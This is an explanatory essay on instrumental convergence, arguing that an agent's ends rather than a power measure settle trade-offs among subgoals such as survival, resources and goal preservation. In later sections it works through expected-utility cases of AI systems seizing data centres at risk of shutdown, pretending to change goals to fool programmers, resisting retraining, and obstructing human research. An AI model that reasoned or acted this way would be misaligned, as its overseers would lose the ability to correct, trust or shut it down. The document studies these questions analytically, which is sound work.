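# Why an agent's ends, not a measure of power, settle trade-offs among its instrumental subgoals

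## Subgoals that most ends share, and what happens when they conflict

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. An agent is anything that has goals and beliefs and acts in whatever way it expects to serve its goals best, such as a person, a company, or perhaps an AI system. Its *ends* are the things it values for their own sake, and its *means* are the things it values because they lead to those ends. If one person saves money to travel and her neighbour saves for a house, they have different ends but share a means. A stranger could guess that both want money, because money serves so many ends.

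A *convergent subgoal* is a subgoal that is useful as a means to a wide range of ends. Writers on AI safety took up this idea because the designers of an AI system may not know what ends it has acquired. If most ends lead to the same few subgoals, an observer can still predict something about the system. But an agent often has to give up some of one convergent subgoal to get more of another, and a list of subgoals doesn't show how much of one it would give up for another.

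### Two lists of subgoals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew up the first influential list of these subgoals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, behave like rational economic agents, protect their goals from modification, keep themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he sorted them into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

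His standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. Faster computers would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. It also has a reason to resist a programmer who wants it to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. These subgoals follow from the chess goal and facts about what playing chess requires, without the designers asking for them.

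The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual definition. Something is a convergent instrumental value if attaining it would raise the chance that an agent achieves its goal, and if this holds for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are then likely to pursue it. Bostrom named five such values:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can act for its goal later;
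- goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present final goals, because a future self with other goals would work for those instead;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning makes for better decisions;
- technological perfection, which means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into the outputs it values;
- resource acquisition, because matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any project.

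The lists overlap almost entirely. Omohundro counts the protection of goals as part of self-protection, while Bostrom lists it separately, and Omohundro's efficiency is close to Bostrom's technological perfection. Omohundro and Bostrom differ more over the word "drive". Bostrom thinks it suggests a psychological tug that willpower sometimes resists, and he points out that people have a convergent reason to file their tax returns without having any drive to do so. The distinction matters because a psychological drive might persist whatever the circumstances, whereas a reason to pursue a means lasts only as long as pursuing it gains the agent more than it gives up.

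Bostrom notes drawbacks to most of the subgoals he lists. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own, and it may prefer to have less if thinking takes up time and storage. New technology has to be useful enough to justify the effort of obtaining it and learning to use it. An agent might even discard part of its own goals if that part takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely ever to affect a decision. Omohundro similarly describes a very poor system that accepts payment to alter its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. The system gives up some protection of its goals to gain resources, and neither author treats such trade-offs as exceptions to the theory.

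Suppose a system's end is to prove as many mathematical theorems as it can, and it has a fixed budget. It can spend the money on self-preservation, through backup copies and better security, or on resource acquisition, by buying more computers. Both purchases would help it prove theorems, but it can't afford both in full. We can infer from the lists that the system has some reason to make each purchase, but not how it should divide the money. Omohundro's rule for dividing resources is to equalise what one more unit adds to expected utility in each use, so applying it requires the system's utility function.

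### Power as a name for all of them

Later writers grouped the subgoals under the concept of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that this concept plays little explicit role in the original papers of Omohundro and Bostrom, and that many subsequent researchers made it central. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), for example, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes each of Bostrom's five values as something that promotes an agent's power to achieve its objectives. By power he means, loosely, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. He also suggests thinking of it as the number of options an agent has, since more options make it more likely that one leads to an outcome the agent prefers. On this understanding, power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition".

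Carlsmith illustrates the point with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team was rewarded for touching the objects, yet both learned strategies that depended on controlling them. The hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them, although a ramp was of no obvious direct use to a hider. This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak because, as Carlsmith notes, it's unclear how much planning the players did, and because the trainers seem to have built the arena to see whether tool use would emerge. The ramps were also a resource only because of the game, and controlling them would have been worth much less in an arena where nobody could climb over anything.

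Tarsney thinks that many, perhaps all, of the proposed convergent subgoals can be classed as power. An agent loses all power to pursue its goals when it dies, and resources, information and better cognition all add to what it can achieve. He says one could argue that every plausible convergent subgoal is a form of power or contributes to it, but he doesn't make that argument or rely on it. However, he reports that Gallow accepts some convergent subgoals without counting power-seeking among them, and that Thorstad finds the existing formal arguments for convergent power-seeking unconvincing.

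Even if the grouping is right, it doesn't make power a *common currency*, a single scale for valuing every subgoal whatever the agent's ends. If it did, backup copies and computers would differ only in how much power they provide, and the theorem-proving system should buy whichever provides more per unit of money. An observer could then predict the purchase by the same calculation, without knowing that the system's goal is to prove theorems.

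Grouping subgoals together as forms of power doesn't determine how much of one is worth giving up for another. Coal and violins are both goods, but no one can work out the price of a violin in coal from that. Likewise, Carlsmith's loose definition helps to decide what counts as power, but it doesn't fix how many computers a backup copy is worth, and it was never meant to. One of his remarks about people suggests that much depends on the effort required. He writes that most people don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The money is the same in both cases, but founding the company takes far more effort, and whether that effort is worthwhile depends on what else the person cares about.

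A conflict like the one over the budget therefore raises two separate questions. One is what settles it for the agent, which has its own ends to go by, and the other is what an observer can predict without knowing those ends. A measure of power might be useless for the first question and still help somewhat with the second.

### The vocabulary of choice

Decision theorists usually describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, outcomes are the things a person has non-instrumental preferences about, states are the facts outside her control that affect which outcome she gets, and acts are what she can choose between. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. Since the word sometimes suggests mere usefulness, *terminal utility* is a safer name for the number that measures how good an outcome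 is by the agent's own ends. The *expected utility* of an act $A$ is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome $o$ weighted by its probability given that act:

$$EU(A)=\sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella guarantees only 4 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

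So two walkers with the same forecast and the same ranking of outcomes can rationally make opposite choices, because they differ in *how much* they mind getting wet. The umbrella is a means, and its worth to each of them comes from the gaps between the utilities of the outcomes. (Only the relative size of the gaps matters. Doubling every utility, or adding 3 to each, never changes which act comes out best.)

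Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the traditional argument that an agent will waste its resources if it doesn't maximise expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can pay for trip after trip and end up where she began. Bostrom replies, in effect, that an agent may lose little by some kinds of incoherence if nobody is around to exploit them. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own analysis but doubts that optimisation must produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four standing challenges, including risk aversion and goods that are hard to compare. Expected utility is best treated here as the standard account of what a rational agent would do, but how closely any trained system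 fits it is an empirical question.

Most of the formal work on power borrows its vocabulary from *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. A *state* is the agent's current situation, including anything its earlier actions have changed. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a numerical *reward* and moves to another state. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, usually between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent multiplies a reward one step away by $\gamma$, a reward two steps away by $\gamma^2$, and so on, and tries to make the expected total as large as possible.

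In these models, the agent's terminal utility is the discounted total of its rewards. Tarsney points out that this is already a fairly specific assumption about an agent's final goals. For instance, an agent that cared only about how bad its worst moment was would not add up rewards.

The *value function* assigns to each state the expected total that an agent can obtain from there if it acts well from then on. In symbols, with $s$ for the present state, $a$ for an action, $r$ for the reward and $s'$ for the next state,

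$$V(s)=\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected amount. Return to the theorem-proving system and suppose that it has three steps left, that each theorem is worth a reward of 1, and that nothing threatens it. With its present computers it can prove one theorem per step. Alternatively it can spend a step installing new computers, prove nothing during that step, and prove two theorems in each step afterwards.

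With a discount factor of 0.9, if the system installs the computers first, it earns no reward for that step but reaches a state with two steps left and a value of 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. If it proves a theorem first, it earns a reward of 1 and reaches a state worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. At the start, installing is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42 and proving a theorem is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, so the system should install the computers. With a discount factor of 0.5, installing is worth 1.5 and proving a theorem is worth 1.75, so the system should not install the computers, even though they would still double its output.

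In this calculation, resources such as the computers count only through the theorems that the system can prove with them in the remaining steps, discounted as its ends require. If the system were in danger of destruction, survival would count in the same way, through the theorems that it would never prove if destroyed.

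## How an agent's ends set the exchange rate between its subgoals

Suppose two theorem-proving systems have the same skills, computers and beliefs. The patient system values every theorem equally, whenever it is proved. The impatient system values a theorem proved after this year only a tenth as much as one proved this year. Both face a danger at the end of the year, and one more backup copy would raise each system's chance of surviving it from 0.90 to 0.95. Each expects to prove 200 theorems afterwards if it survives. If a theorem proved this year counts as 1, the copy adds 0.05 × 200 = 10 to the patient system's expected utility, but only 1 to the impatient system's.

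Suppose renting a computer would add 4 theorems this year and none later, so it is worth 4 to both systems. The patient system should give up as many as 2.5 rented computers for the copy, and the impatient system should give up at most a quarter of one. Both systems have a use for the copy and the computer and agree about what each would do, so they differ only in how much later theorems matter to them.

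The same reasoning works for any means. Write $m$ for the amount of it that the agent has. The expected utility added per small extra unit is

$$\frac{\partial EU}{\partial m}=\sum_o \frac{\partial P(o)}{\partial m}\,U(o)$$

Each term multiplies how much an extra unit of the means changes an outcome's probability, which is a fact about the world, by the agent's utility for that outcome. The changes in probability sum to zero because the probabilities of all the outcomes always sum to one. So if the agent values all the affected outcomes equally, an extra unit of the means is worth nothing to it.

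The *shadow price* of a means, as economists use the term, is the terminal utility an agent gains from one more unit of it, put to its best use. An agent's *exchange rate* between two means is the ratio of their shadow prices, which is 10 to 4 for the patient system and 1 to 4 for the impatient one. Some differences in ends leave this ratio unchanged. A system that cared half as much about every theorem, early or late, would have the same exchange rates as the patient system, because both of its shadow prices would be half as large.

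### Omohundro's balancing rule

If the last dollar spent on computers adds more expected utility than the last dollar spent on backup copies, the agent gains by moving a dollar from copies to computers. It can keep gaining this way until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount.

Omohundro derived this rule from a simple problem in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007). Two programs share a fixed amount of space on a computer, and the aim is to minimize their total running time. Each runs faster with more space, though the benefit shrinks as the space grows. If an extra unit of space would speed up one program more than the other, that program should get it, so at the best division an extra unit would speed up both equally. Omohundro compares this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressures on either side are equal. He then extends the argument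 to anything a system can divide among its parts, including learning time and the effort spent proving different theorems.

Omohundro called the rule the "Resource Balance Principle". In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he applied it to the space in a body for a heart and lungs, and said that at the optimum "the marginal increase in expected utility must be the same" for each organ. He applied it to memories too. A system keeps memories only to make better decisions later, so it should give full space to a lesson about tigers that might save its life, compress less important memories, and perhaps forget the least useful ones. The abstract of his *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) calls the rule "a universal principle", and he restated it in 2013 in nearly the same terms.

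The rule is universal in the sense that every expected-utility maximiser should balance its resources, but they won't all arrive at the same division. Suppose that the two programs are alike and that running time is inversely proportional to space. Someone who wants to minimise total running time should give them half the space each. Someone who minds a second's delay in one program four times as much as in the other should give it two-thirds. (The equality also assumes that the agent spends something on each use and can adjust in small steps. If even the first dollar of protection adds less than the last dollar of output, the agent should buy no protection at all.)

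Omohundro sometimes describes self-preservation as if almost nothing could outweigh it. In the Summit talk, he assigns the lowest possible utility to an outcome in which the agent dies, and concludes that the agent will do almost anything to avoid it. This doesn't follow if the lowest utility is finite. Cutting the risk of death by one in a thousand then raises expected utility by only a thousandth of the gap between living and dying, and his balancing rule implies that at some point the next cut sacrifices more utility than it adds.

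### One budget and three sets of ends

A simple model makes the dependence on ends exact. An agent has a budget of 1, and spends $x$ of it on protection and $1-x$ on present output. The spending on output yields $\sqrt{1-x}$ units of work now, and the spending on protection secures $\sqrt{x}$ units of work later. The square roots mean that each further bit of spending achieves less than the one before. The agent's ends enter only through $w$, the weight it gives to later work relative to present work:

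$$U(x)=\sqrt{1-x}+w\sqrt{x}$$

At the best split, a little more protection adds exactly as much utility as the lost output takes away:

$$\frac{w}{2\sqrt{x}}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{1-x}}$$

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives $x=w^2/(1+w^2)$. The table shows the result for three agents. Its last column gives each agent's exchange rate at an even split, which is the ratio of the two sides of the equation at $x=0.5$.

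| Weight on later work ($w$) | Best share for protection | Best share for output | Output spending it would give up for one more unit of protection spending, at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 |

All three agents face the same technology and the same options, and they share the same subgoals, since each devotes some resources to protection and some to output. Yet one devotes nine times as much to protection as another. As $w$ rises from zero, the best share for protection passes through every value from 0 to just below 1, so the facts about protection and output don't rule out any of these splits.

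Once each agent has reached its own best split, it would trade a little protection spending for output spending one for one, because the budget lets it convert them at that rate. A market can similarly bring agents with different ends to the same prices. The agents then differ in how much they buy rather than in the rate at which they would trade the last unit.

The agents do agree that a larger budget is better. With a budget of $B$, the highest utility an agent can reach is $\sqrt{B(1+w^2)}$, which rises with $B$ whatever the weight $w$. We can therefore measure the harm from a bad split as an equivalent loss of budget. For the agent with $w=3$, an even split is as bad as losing 20% of its budget and dividing the rest in the way that is best for it. The split that is best for $w=1/3$ is as bad as losing 64%.

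### Why one score can't match both agents

No score that ignores agents' ends can predict which situation every agent will choose, whether it counts resources, options, or anything else about what an agent could do. Compare a *fortified* situation, in which the agent has spent 0.9 on protection, with a *productive* one, in which it has spent 0.1. For the agent with $w=3$, the fortified situation has a utility of 3.16 and the productive one 1.90, so it chooses the fortified one. For the agent with $w=1/3$, the utilities are 0.63 and 1.05, so it chooses the productive one. A score that ignores their ends ranks the two situations the same way for both agents, so it can't predict both choices.

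No score that ignores ends can match both agents' choices. The two agents have the same abilities, beliefs and options, so such a score has to be the same for both. Ranking the fortified situation higher contradicts the choice of the agent with $w=1/3$, and ranking the productive situation higher contradicts the choice of the agent with $w=3$. A tie matches neither agent, because neither is indifferent.

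The proof needs only one fact from the example, which is that two otherwise identical agents strictly prefer different situations. It applies to every score of this kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet. However, it doesn't show that such scores are usually wrong. Both agents would rather have a budget of 2 than 1, and a score that counts resources ranks those budgets correctly for each of them.

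We could instead look for a score that fits a particular agent, rather than one that fits everyone. Let $V$ be that agent's value function, and let $M$ be the score. Offered situations $s$ and $t$, a rational agent takes the one with the higher $V$, and is indifferent if they're equal. If $M$ matches the agent's choice for every pair, then $M(s)>M(t)$ exactly when $V(s)>V(t)$, so $M$ orders situations just as $V$ does. The numbers themselves can differ, since doubling or cubing all of them wouldn't change the order.

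If the agent also chooses between gambles, a score that ranks every situation correctly can still predict the wrong choice. The two walkers deciding about an umbrella, for example, ranked the outcomes in the same order but chose differently. A score whose average predicts every choice between gambles can differ from the value function only in its unit and zero point.

If we define power as an agent's ability to get what it wants, then a rational agent does take the option with more power, but this only restates the claim that it takes the option with the higher value. We also can't apply the claim without knowing what the agent wants, which a power measure leaves out.

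### What consistent trade-offs reveal

An agent can have exchange rates without writing down a utility function. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that an agent must behave as if it had such rates, or else waste something it cares about. His main example, from a 2000 psychology experiment, is Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs. Most of the subjects got angry at Robert for even considering the question.

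Yudkowsky supposes that Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. For $100,000 he can buy a dialysis machine that will save three lives, and for $10,000 he can train nurses in hygiene and save an expected hundred. If he paid $1 million for a transplant that saved one person when he could still have bought ten such machines, he would have saved one life with money that could have saved thirty. To leave no way of saving more lives with the same money, he has to apply the same cut-off to every option, for example by accepting whatever costs less than $500,000 per life and rejecting whatever costs more. A dollar then has a shadow price of 1/500,000 of a life, although Robert doesn't value dollars for their own sake.

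Yudkowsky qualifies this result. Robert may have to pass up an excellent option because it costs more than his whole budget. If nothing on offer costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, his choices fit any price in that range. He also needn't have a price in mind, since he could keep rearranging his spending until he found no way to save more lives.

Yudkowsky extends the point about lives and dollars from Robert, who wants only one thing, to Alice, who likes several kinds of fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, or four apples per orange, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is three fewer apples than she started with and no more oranges. Yudkowsky argues that if no single set of relative values could explain her trades, some other series of trades would have left her with more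 fruit.

A consistent agent's exchange rate can vary with what it already has. Alice might reasonably give up more apples for an orange when she has plenty of apples than when she has few. In the budget model, the agent with $w=3$ would give up three units of output spending for one of protection at an even split, but only one unit at its best split. Consistency requires that the agent's rates at different holdings never lead it to accept a sequence of trades that leaves it worse off for nothing.

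Yudkowsky is also explicit that the theorem doesn't settle which things to value more, or by how much. Robert might value the life of one ten-year-old as much as the lives of five seventy-year-olds, and he could apply that exchange rate consistently too. The agents with $w=1/3$ and $w=3$ are both coherent.

To infer an agent's exchange rates from its behaviour, an observer needs a resource that works like money. The agent must never mind having more of it, amounts of it must add up, and spending it must matter to the agent only because of what else it could get with it. Energy or computing time might work. If an agent will spend up to 10 units of energy on a backup copy and up to 4 on a computer, the observer can infer that it would give up 2.5 computers for a copy. But this measure works for only one agent at a time, because another agent might spend at most 1 unit on the same copy, and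 a unit of energy is usually worth less to an agent that already has a lot of it.

Without an assumption of this kind, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that exact history highest (AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*). In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, AI Impacts imagines an airline boasting that it has "money pumped" a customer, who isn't worried. A traveller who pays to fly away and back ends up where she began with less money, but she wanted the trip. No one can call her trades wasteful without assuming something about what she cares about.

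### Agents with a range instead of a rate

The argument so far assumes that the agent can compare any two options. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that anyone has shown that advanced AI systems must be able to do this. In the standard theorem, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms. One axiom, *completeness*, requires that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The theorem doesn't cover what happens to an agent that violates an axiom. Thornley traces the claim that such agents can be exploited to Omohundro's 2007 paper, and argues that Omohundro overlooked completeness.

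An agent with incomplete preferences has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. In his example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. We can test whether it is merely indifferent by adding a dollar to the egg. An indifferent agent would then take the egg and the dollar, but an agent with a gap may still prefer neither option, even though it prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

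A measure of power is no substitute when an agent's ends don't settle the matter. A dollar is about as clear a case of a convergent means as there is, so any power measure that counts money has to score the egg with a dollar above the egg alone. At most one of the two can then have the same score as the album, but the agent has no preference between the album and either of them. The measure therefore implies a preference that the agent lacks. An ordinary value function has the same problem, so in these cases the agent's ends don't supply an exact exchange rate.

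An agent's ends may still supply a range of exchange rates. Suppose that an agent has no single weight $w$ for later work, and prefers one split of its budget to another only if it is better for every weight between 1 and 3. It will reject any split that gives protection less than 0.5 or more than 0.9 of the budget, because some other split is better for every weight in the range. It can't rank the splits in between. An observer who knows this agent's ends can predict only that protection will get between 0.5 and 0.9 of the budget.

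Such an agent could lose a dollar without ever going against its preferences. Starting with the egg, it might swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. He argues that this policy prevents all such losses from incomplete preferences without requiring the agent to act against any preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that it knows what trades are coming and that it can reason backwards from them.

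I think this is a good answer to the claim that coherence requires an agent to have exact rates, but it makes the agent harder to predict from its current options alone. An agent that once turned down the egg must keep the album, while one that never had the egg could choose either the album or the reduced egg. A score based only on those two options can't capture that difference.

### Agents that don't calculate

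Another objection is that real agents can't do these calculations. A planner with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps has a hundred billion billion sequences to compare. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems, and Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), a set of slides from Omohundro's company, describes full rationality as too computationally demanding.

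Omohundro answers that thinking itself uses resources, so the agent should balance it against other uses of those resources. This could start a regress, in which the agent thinks about how long to think about how long to think. But in the Stanford talk he argues that the regress stops when acting has a higher expected utility than further thought.

The budget model shows why a rule of thumb can be the sensible choice. Always splitting the budget evenly is optimal for an agent with $w=1$. If $w$ is 3 or 1/3, the agent loses the equivalent of a fifth of its budget, but the rule is still better if finding the exact split would use up more than that. An observer could then predict an even split for all three agents without knowing their ends. If $w=10$, though, the agent loses about two-fifths of its budget by following the rule, so it is worth spending more to find the exact split. An agent's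 ends therefore determine how much it loses by using the rule, even when it is right not to consult them for a particular choice.

Many agents never chose their rules. The Self-Aware Systems slides suggest that the systems we care about are irrational but not arbitrarily so, because something else has shaped them for a purpose. Evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, and AI researchers shape AI systems to behave in ways they consider beneficial. A rule shaped this way can build in exchange rates that served the purpose well in the original conditions but serve it badly elsewhere. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Chasing rivals away presumably helped its ancestors to breed, but here it used up time and energy without gaining any territory.

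Omohundro expects self-improving systems to find and remove such faults in advance, whereas evolution corrects only those that arise. His argument is about what a system would have reason to do if it could inspect and redesign itself, and it doesn't show that any existing system does so. To predict the choice of an agent like the bird, we need to know its rule. If the rule were to take whichever option leaves more money, counting money would predict the agent's behaviour better than working out what would serve its ends. But the count would work because of that rule, and it would fail for another system whose rule was to keep its batteries full.

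## Four conflicts between subgoals, worked through

### Resources against survival

Suppose an AI system runs on one data centre and has a chance to gain control of nine more. If the attempt fails, its operators will shut it down for good. A system that cared only about surviving would not try, however small the risk, and one that cared only about acquiring resources would try unless failure was certain. A system with other ends has to compare what it has with what it might gain.

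Put its utility on a scale where 0 is what it gets if the attempt fails and 1 is what it gets with all ten data centres. Let $v$ be the value of its present situation on that scale, and $p$ the probability of failure. The attempt has an expected utility of $(1-p)\times 1+p\times 0=1-p$, so the system should make it when

$$p<1-v$$

A theorem-proving system that values every theorem equally, and can prove ten times as many with ten data centres as with one, has $v=0.1$. It should accept any risk below 90%. A system whose end is to keep a digital archive readable gains much less from expanding, because one data centre is nearly enough and the other nine would only hold spare copies. Suppose it has $v=0.95$. It should then accept only a risk below 5%. Both systems would gain the same options by going from one data centre to ten, but at a risk of 50% only the theorem prover should expand.

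The archive keeper still has some use for more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, after making them, keeps acquiring resources so that it can keep rechecking its work. He adds the condition that acquiring them has no relevant drawback for the agent, and a risk of shutdown is usually a relevant drawback.

How large a cost depends on what would be left afterwards. The paperclips would still exist if the agent didn't, whereas the archive might decay without its keeper. If failure leaves the agent with a value of $d$ instead of 0, it should accept when

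$$p<\frac{1-v}{1-d}$$

Suppose the paperclip agent gives its count a 98% chance of being right if it stops now, 99% if it continues with what it has, and 100% with the extra resources. Then $d=0.98$ and $v=0.99$, and it should accept any risk of destruction up to 50% to get those resources, even though it already has almost everything it wants. In an extreme case, $d$ is greater than $v$. For example, LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals, where the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control.

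People can change the choice by changing $v$. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that whether an AI attacks humanity depends mainly on the utility it expects from cooperation relative to conflict. An AI that might well lose has a weaker motive to fight than one that is sure to win. If its operators offered the theorem prover enough computing time to raise $v$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the greatest risk it should accept would fall from 90% to 50%, whereas offering it spare copies of the archive would leave that limit at 90%.

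### Survival against keeping one's goals

Bostrom thinks that for an agent, keeping its final goals is in a sense more fundamental than surviving. A software agent can move to other hardware or duplicate itself, so it may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as something with the same goals continues. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, tell a story in which an agent instead gives up part of its goal to survive.

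The agent in the story is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason across many domains, and it cares only about the number of paperclips in existence. It raises itself to roughly human intelligence, and its programmers begin to worry that it will turn them into paperclips. They don't want to switch off an invention that could make them famous, so they ask it what would reassure them. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once shutdown was no longer a threat, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. The change is an improvement by its original utility function because it expects more paperclips to result.

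Some invented numbers can illustrate the calculation. Suppose a system whose only goal is still making paperclips would make 1,000 of them if left running, a system with divided goals would make 500, and pretending to change would fool the programmers 40% of the time.

| What the system does | Chance of staying on | Paperclips if it stays on | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly keeps its goal | 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 |
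| Really changes its goal | 0.90 | 500 | 450 |
| Pretends to change its goal | 0.36 | 1,000 | 360 |

(The 0.36 is 0.4 × 0.9, since even a successful pretence leaves the programmers as wary as a real change would.)

Miller and colleagues argue that the system gains from the change itself because other agents are responding to what it values, so acting reformed while keeping its old goal would not be enough. In their example, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner will shoot you unless your values really change. To make the change, the system needs to expect a gain as measured by its old utility function, which will usually happen only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals.

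Several things would reverse the choice. If the programmers were more trusting and left an openly single-minded system running six times in ten, keeping the goal would yield 600 expected paperclips. If pretending worked more than half the time, it would be better than changing the goal. A system with little to fear would have no reason to pretend or change its goal. The system's ends matter too, because they determine how much it loses by dividing its efforts. If it wanted one proof that needed all its computing power, a successor that gave the work half its effort would never finish. It would then do best to pretend, which gives it a 36% chance of continuing to run with its goal intact.

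An agent that changes its goals once may judge the next change by different standards. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a utility function that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. Both agree, because their new utility functions value the extra thumbtacks more than the lost paperclips. The agent that began by wanting only paperclips now wants to get rid of them. It could have prevented this by agreeing to the first change only if it came with a strong aversion to any later change that its original utility function would count as a loss.

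Survival can also come to outweigh almost everything else. An earlier draft by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, presents a thought experiment in which many AGIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, and falling slightly behind means death. Suppose an AGI obtains more resources the more weight its utility function gives to influencing other agents. Unless the AGIs can agree to limit that weight, the survivors will be those that care about almost nothing but influence. An observer could then predict a good deal about the survivors without knowing what any of them originally wanted, but only because the competition had removed the agents that chose differently.

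### Self-improvement against keeping one's goals

A more capable agent can usually do more for its goals, so many writers expect an AI that can improve itself to do so. Omohundro called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and thought trying to prevent it was hopeless. He suggested that a system designed to feel sick at the thought of changing its own code might build other agents to run the improved computations. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, also says that AIs able to improve themselves probably will.

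The law professor Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He points out that people fear building a powerful AI because its goals may differ from theirs, and that an AI has the same reason to fear its own successor. An AI should therefore refuse to build an improved system, or to be retrained into one, if that system would be likely to work against what the AI now values.

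AI1 might try to avoid this by training AI2 on exactly the same objective. Salib replies that a system can learn goals that differ from the objective used to train it. Suppose training rewarded AI1 for making paperclips, and it came to value bending metal into the right shape. The same training might lead AI2 to discover that casting paperclips is faster, and to value casting. AI2 would make more paperclips, but AI1 never valued paperclips themselves. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in a setting where chests outnumbered keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. The experiment shows that a learned goal can differ from the training objective, but not how often a retrained system's goals would differ from its predecessor's.

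AI1 faces a similar gamble to the system with one data centre. Let $v$ be the value of staying as it is, on a scale where a successor with the same goals is worth 1 and a successor with different goals is worth 0. AI1 should prefer improving at once to never improving if the chance that its goals carry over exceeds $v$. The archive keeper would need to be more than 95% sure, while the theorem prover would need to be only a little over 10% sure. So the danger Salib describes isn't enough by itself to make AI1 refuse to improve.

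His case is stronger if AI1 can wait. He expects an AI to understand the danger before it can improve itself, and to be able to improve itself before it can reliably give a successor its own goals. He therefore predicts progress will level off for a time at around human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. Suppose the theorem prover has a 50% chance of passing on its goals if it improves itself now, and would lose only a tenth of the value by waiting until it can pass them on safely. Waiting is then worth 0.9 and improving now 0.5, so even the theorem prover should wait.

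The risk of being replaced could reverse this. If the theorem prover had a 60% chance of being replaced by its developers before it solved the problem, waiting would be worth only 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and it should improve now. Salib notes that developers are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. He takes this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but an AI that couldn't do so would have a reason to hurry. Impatience would also favor improving now, because a system that cared little about later theorems would lose more by waiting.

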